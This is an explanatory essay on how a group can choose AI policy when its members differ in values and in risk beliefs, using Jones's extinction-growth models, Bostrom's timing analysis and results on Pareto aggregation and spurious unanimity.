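Random draws have a similar weakness. If the system chooses between Benefit's policy and Safety's with equal odds for each reply, someone who asks the same dangerous question ten times has a 99.9 per cent chance of getting at least one full answer. An even compromise on each reply therefore gives Benefit nearly everything over a conversation. The developers could make one draw and keep to it for every user, but then one side would lose.

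## Public policies on AI when members disagree about values and risks

Each user can choose how blunt a chatbot is, but everyone shares the risk of human extinction from a dangerous AI system, so a country needs a single policy on such systems. Its citizens may disagree about that policy because they want different things or because they have different beliefs about how dangerous the systems are. A committee of utilities works much better for disagreements about wants than about beliefs.

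### A model of growth and extinction

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) gives a model simple enough for a committee to use. Society chooses how many years, T, to run an AI that makes consumption per person grow at a rate g but carries a risk of extinction at a rate d per year. A run of T years multiplies consumption by e^(gT), and humanity survives it with probability e^(−dT). The model treats all the growth and risk as arriving at once, and survivors keep the higher consumption for ever. Being dead has a utility of 0, so society should choose the T that maximizes e^(−dT) × u(c), where u(c) is the utility of consumption c after the run.

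One more year of AI raises consumption by g, but with probability d it kills people. Jones measures that loss by how many years of consumption a year of life is worth, v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c)), where u(c) is the utility of consuming c for a year and u′(c) is the marginal utility of consumption. Running the AI longer is worthwhile while d × v(c) is less than g, so society should stop when v(c) reaches g/d. For the United States, Jones values a year of life at about $250,000 and puts yearly consumption per person at about $40,000, so v is about 6 today.

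How fast v rises with consumption depends on the curvature of utility, meaning how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. A committee might have three members who differ only in this curvature. If today's consumption counts as 1, their utility functions are as follows.

| Member | Curvature | Utility u(c) | Highest possible utility | Value of a year of life v(c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
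| Bold | 1 | 6 + ln c | no limit | 6 + ln c |
| Middle | 2 | 7 − 1/c | 7 | 7c − 1 |
| Cautious | 3 | 6.5 − 1/(2c²) | 6.5 | 6.5c² − 0.5 |

Bold, Middle and Cautious all assign today's life a utility of 6. For Bold, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. For Middle, infinite wealth would make life only a sixth better than it is now, and for Cautious only a twelfth better.

### Three members who agree about the danger

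Suppose g is 10 per cent and d is 1 per cent. The American economy has grown by about 2 per cent a year, but Jones chose a much higher rate to give AI the benefit of the doubt, and describes the risk figure as made up. Each member wants to stop when v reaches 10.

| Member | Preferred run | Consumption multiplied by | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 40 years | 55 | 33% |
| Middle | 4.5 years | 1.57 | 4% |
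| Cautious | 2.4 years | 1.27 | 2% |

Each member's expected utility rises as the run lengthens, up to that member's preferred length, and then falls. All three therefore prefer 2.4 years to anything shorter and 40 years to anything longer. Between those limits, a longer run is better for Bold and worse for Cautious, so any two lengths are unranked and every length is undominated.

Maximizing a weighted sum of utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, would give a single length. With equal weights on the functions in the table, that length is about 5.4 years. Longer runs add very little benefit for Middle and Cautious, while the risk keeps growing at the same rate.

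Without agreed weights, the outcome again depends on the default. The AI's licence will end after 2.4 years if it expires unless all three members renew it, but it can last 40 years if it runs until all three agree to end it.

The committee could also reconsider Bold's membership. In Jones's model, someone whose utility function has a curvature of 1 or less would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of economics assumes a higher curvature. Without Bold, only runs between 2.4 and 4.5 years would remain undominated. But excluding a member because her utility function has unwelcome implications is itself a judgement about values, which Bold could reasonably challenge.

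The committee reaches a determinate recommendation if the AI is dangerous enough. No member wants to start if v is at least g/d. Since v is 6 today for all three, they all vote against starting once d reaches g/6, or about 1.7 per cent a year. Below that threshold, their preferred runs change with the risk as follows.

| Yearly risk d | Bold | Middle | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 140 years | 11 years | 5.7 years |
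| 1% | 40 years | 4.5 years | 2.4 years |
| 1.5% | 6.7 years | 0.9 years | 0.5 years |
| 1.7% or more | none | none | none |

Evidence that the risk is lower makes the members disagree more. If research showed that the risk was 0.5 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the minimum run that they all support would rise from 2.4 to 5.7 years, but the disputed range above it would grow from about 38 to 134 years.

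The unanimous refusal at 1.7 per cent depends on the members placing the same value on a year of life today. Jones points out that poorer people would take such gambles more readily, because extra consumption means more to them. Someone with Middle's curvature and half the average consumption has a v of 2.5 and would start at any risk below 4 per cent. For someone with twice the average consumption, v is 13 and the limit is about 0.8 per cent. A committee representing the whole world would therefore disagree over a much wider range of risks than three average Americans would.

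### If AI also lengthens lives

Jones's second model adds medical progress. Society now decides whether to adopt the AI at all, and adoption carries a single, immediate risk of extinction. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. With it, growth rises to 10 per cent, or consumption becomes infinite at once, and mortality may fall by half. The table gives the highest risk of extinction at which adoption is worthwhile. (Jones uses a curvature of 1.01 for the first row.)

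| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the mortality | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

For the two more cautious members, longer lives matter far more than infinite wealth, because extra consumption soon loses its value for them while extra years of life don't. Jones discounts future life at 1 per cent a year on top of mortality, so halving mortality lowers the total discount rate from 2 per cent to 1.5 per cent. This raises the value of the future by a third even if consumption never changes, which is enough to justify a 25 per cent risk.

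Longer lives also change which risks the committee agrees on. With faster growth alone, all members accept a risk of extinction below 1.9 per cent and reject one above 35 per cent. If mortality halves as well, those limits rise to 26.5 and 57.2 per cent. All members then accept a 20 per cent risk, which divides them when faster growth is the only benefit.

That result is a reason to examine the assumptions closely. Jones acknowledges that the model treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, and that many people would disagree. The weight on future generations also matters. With curvature 2 and infinite consumption, lowering the discount rate before mortality from 1 per cent to −0.45 per cent reduces the limit from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if lives stay the same length, but raises it from 30.4 to 91.2 per cent if mortality halves.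 The model adds up the utility of everyone who will ever live, so it counts longer lives for all future generations as an enormous gain. A member who thinks that extinction is worse than the sum of the individual deaths needs a different utility function, because changing the curvature alone would not capture that view.

### Whether to pause

The first two models leave out the option of waiting until AI is safer. Houlden's extension of Jones's *The AI Dilemma* (2024) adds this option. A correction in August 2025 reported that the original code had stopped at local optima, and that pausing is in fact optimal in some of the cases.

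In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts only people who are already alive. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. An immediate launch would increase their life expectancy if (1 − risk) × 1,400 is more than 40, so for any risk below 97 per cent. If success raised their remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, the risk would have to be below a third.

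When waiting makes AI safer, Bostrom usually recommends a delay of at most a few years. The longest delays are recommended when safety progress is of intermediate speed, because very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress makes it pointless. For many settings of his model, he favours developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

Bostrom's conclusion depends heavily on whose lives count. Suppose a committee of two must choose a launch date. A launch today has a 20 per cent risk of killing everyone, and the risk falls continuously at 10 per cent a year. One member wants to maximise the life expectancy of people now alive, and uses Bostrom's figures of 40 and 1,400 years. The other wants to maximise the chance that humanity survives to a successful launch, and thinks that other dangers would end humanity at a rate of 0.1 per cent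 a year in the meantime. The first would launch after about three and a half months, when the risk is still 19 per cent. The second would wait 30 years, until it is 1 per cent. They agree on every probability, and every date in between is undominated. Bostrom sets aside the interests of future generations, and according to a note on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a judgement about the best timing overall would have to consider other factors.

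*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) studies a regulator who does not know how productive safety research is. The regulator wants to promise limits on both the monthly risk of catastrophe and how far AI development falls behind schedule. These promises count as a guarantee only if they hold at every level of productivity the regulator cannot rule out. This applies the unanimity rule to a committee of possible productivity levels instead of people.

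In Gan's main scenario, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous without new safety knowledge. Reducing the danger enough takes at least 17.2 months of safety research with all of a laboratory's computing power. Development would take 18 months at full speed and may be extended by 12 months, to 30. It is therefore impossible to keep both promises if safety research is less than 57 per cent (17.2/30) as productive as the scenario assumes. If even one member thinks it might be only half as productive, a guarantee is ruled out.

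Gan proposes putting all computing power into safety research first and then repeating the original development path. The laboratory's computing power quadruples each year, so if it starts a year late, it can follow the path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half and use some of the rest for further safety research. One version of this policy cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75 per cent to 8 per cent, but customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of AI services. These figures are based on judgements by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, not on measurements.

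The same group has suggested a risk ceiling of 1 per cent per company per month, or about 12 per cent a year. At that risk, all three members in Jones's first model would refuse to start unless AI made consumption grow by more than 72 per cent a year. Anyone defending such a ceiling must therefore appeal to benefits other than growth, such as longer lives, or argue that stricter limits would let a less careful rival take the lead.

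Rivals are a problem for all these models, because a committee can choose the launch date only if it controls the launch. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that in a large enough market firms will race to build human-level AI even when each expects that success would leave it worse off.

The members may disagree less about how much to pay for safety than about which date to choose. Bold, Middle and Cautious place the same value on a year of life today, so they would all pay the same amount for a small reduction in risk. Jones notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) that American policymakers value a life at around $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's output per head. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States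 gave up about 4 per cent of its output to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent.

### Members who disagree about the danger

Suppose two members share Bold's utility function but disagree about d. One puts it at 0.5 per cent a year and wants to run the AI for 140 years, while the other puts it at 2 per cent and does not want to start. The first member is accepting a chance of extinction that is 50 per cent by her own estimate and 94 per cent by the other's.

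The unanimity rule leaves every run from 0 to 140 years undominated, a wider range than the three members with different curvatures produced. Averaging the two beliefs would narrow this range to one answer, but the answer depends on the method. Averaging the yearly risks gives 1.25 per cent, and so a run of 20 years. Averaging the two probabilities of surviving each possible run gives about 34 years. The second method takes into account that a world that has survived for decades is more likely to be the safer one.

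Averaging also treats a belief like a taste. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No‐Betting‐Pareto Dominance*, stress that tastes cannot be wrong, but at least one of two incompatible beliefs may well be. The two members should therefore compare their evidence before they bargain. If they still disagree, even a unanimous vote can mislead them.

### Spurious agreement

In the example of Benefit and Safety, suppose someone proposes a package under which the company releases its model now. If a serious accident follows within a year, the company stops all AI work for five years. If not, it closes its safety team. Benefit thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of no accident, and Safety thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of one. Compared with keeping the current policy, the package changes their utilities as follows.

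| | Benefit | Safety | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No accident | +1 | −2 | −1 |
| Accident | −2 | +1 | −1 |

Each member expects to gain 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so both vote for the package. But their gains add up to −1 whatever happens, so the package is in effect a bet between them that also destroys something of value. Economists call this spurious unanimity, since the members agree only because their beliefs are incompatible.

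The unanimity rule approves it, and so does any rule that satisfies the Pareto condition. This is a serious defect in a method that was attractive mainly because it respects agreement. Benefit and Safety cannot both be right about the odds here, whereas nothing suggested that either was mistaken in the example where both preferred staged release to limited release.

Gilboa and colleagues propose a stricter test, no-betting Pareto dominance. One policy ranks above another only if everyone prefers it given their own beliefs, and everyone would also prefer it under some single set of shared probabilities. If p is the probability of an accident, the package makes Benefit better off only when p is below 1/3 and Safety better off only when p is above 2/3. No value of p satisfies both conditions, so the package fails the test.

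The test does not require comparing Benefit's units with Safety's, but it is closely related to weighted sums. If there are no shared probabilities under which everyone expects to be at least as well off with the package, then some weighted sum of their gains and losses from it is negative in every possible state of the world.

However, the shared probabilities need not match anyone's beliefs. If each member lost only 0.5 in the unfavourable case, the package would pass the test at p = 1/2, although one member puts the probability at 20 per cent and the other at 80. Gabrielle Gayer and colleagues proposed a stronger condition in 2014, under which each member must prefer the policy according to every member's beliefs. The milder package fails this condition because Benefit would expect to lose 0.2 under Safety's probabilities. A board can apply the condition by seating four members instead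 of two, one for each combination of a utility function and a belief. The two new members would each expect to lose 1.4 on the original package and would block it.

### Why one ranking cannot follow everyone's beliefs

Ranking policies by expected utility, using a weighted sum of the members' utilities and an average of their probabilities, conflicts with the Pareto condition. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved this in 1979, and Philippe Mongin proved it in a more general form in 1995. If members have different values and each has precise probabilities, a group that ranks policies by expected utility can satisfy the condition only if everyone with a positive weight has the same probabilities.

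Two side payments show why. First, the board can give Safety either 1 unit if there is an accident or 3 units if there is none. Safety prefers the 1 unit, because 0.8 × 1 is more than 0.2 × 3. Benefit is unaffected, so the board has to follow Safety, which makes sense only if the board thinks an accident is at least 75 per cent likely. Second, the board can give Benefit either 1 unit if there is no accident or 3 units if there is one. Benefit prefers the 1 unit, so the board must think an accident is at most 25 per cent likely. No single probability meets both conditions, so the board has to give one member no weight, which makes the other a dictator.

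In Arrow's setting, the group could avoid a dictator by leaving some options unranked. Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016) show in *Robust Social Decisions* that this helps less when members have precise but different beliefs. Even if the group uses a range of probabilities and leaves policies unranked when the range does not settle how they compare, it must still follow just one member. The unanimity rule avoids this because it never combines the members' utilities into one function, but it then accepts bets like the package.

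### Using the probabilities that members share

Few people have a precise probability of extinction from AI. Danan and colleagues let each member have a range of plausible probabilities. A member then definitely prefers one policy to another only if the first has a higher expected utility under every probability in the range.

Their first theorem applies the Pareto condition to these definite preferences. If the members' values differ enough, the group's utility function must again be a weighted sum, and the group may use only probabilities that every member with a positive weight finds plausible. In their example, the French government thinks a climate policy leaves a 10 to 50 per cent chance of severe warming, while the British government puts the chance at 40 to 60 per cent. The European Commission must use figures between 40 and 50 per cent.

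In Jones's model, using only the range of d that members share can narrow the choice a great deal. Suppose Bold thinks d is between 0.5 and 1.2 per cent, Middle thinks it is between 1 and 2 per cent, and the committee gives their utility functions equal weight. The shared range is 1 to 1.2 per cent, and the undominated runs last from about 6 to 10 years. If the committee used every figure from 0.5 to 2 per cent, anything from no run to a run of 70 years would be undominated.

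Under the narrower answer, a member who claims to know the risk exactly sets the figure for the whole group, provided the others find it plausible. If Bold insisted on 1.2 per cent, the committee would have to use that figure, however weak Bold's evidence was. The rule therefore rewards overconfidence, which seems bad for decisions about a technology that nobody has experience with.

If the ranges do not overlap, the theorem implies that the group must ignore someone. For such cases, Danan and colleagues restrict the Pareto condition to choices between policies whose possible outcomes all members value in the same way, apart from the units and starting points of their scales. Benefit and Safety rank the package's outcomes in opposite orders, so their agreement on it no longer counts. Suppose instead that two audit methods cost the same and each either catches a dangerous fault or misses it.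 Everyone wants to catch the fault, so if both members think the first method is more likely to do so, the board should prefer it. This holds even if their probabilities are quite different, because their agreement does not depend on wanting opposite outcomes.

Under this weaker condition, the group may use any weighted average of the probabilities that its members find plausible. It can keep the whole range, as Markus Brunnermeier and colleagues proposed in 2014, or choose part of it. The range may include figures that no member finds plausible. For example, if one member put d between 0.5 and 0.8 per cent and another between 1.5 and 2 per cent, the group could use 1 per cent.

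A wide range of risk estimates often leaves many policies undominated, and the group can choose among them by deciding how cautious to be. Danan and colleagues show that almost any consistent way of completing the ranking amounts to scoring each policy somewhere between its lowest and highest expected utility. A fully cautious committee scores every run of the AI at the highest plausible risk. With a range of 0.5 to 2 per cent, it would never start the AI, even if all the other estimates were far below 2 per cent. The least cautious committee would use the 0.5 per cent estimate and run the AI for 70 years.

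Mudekereza (2025), in *Robust Social Planning*, begins with experts who disagree about AI and asks what happens if the planner also suspects that their beliefs are distorted. Under the restricted Pareto condition, the planner adopts the belief of a single expert rather than spreading her trust among several. Her criterion treats an average of several models as a statistical artefact with less support than the models it combines. She can average beliefs if the experts have different values, their ranges of beliefs have exactly one belief in common, and those ranges satisfy further assumptions about their shape. Experts on extinction risk are unlikely to meet these conditions by chance, so a planner who wants to draw on several of them may have to accept an incomplete ranking of policies or a less demanding form of protection against the experts' mistakes.
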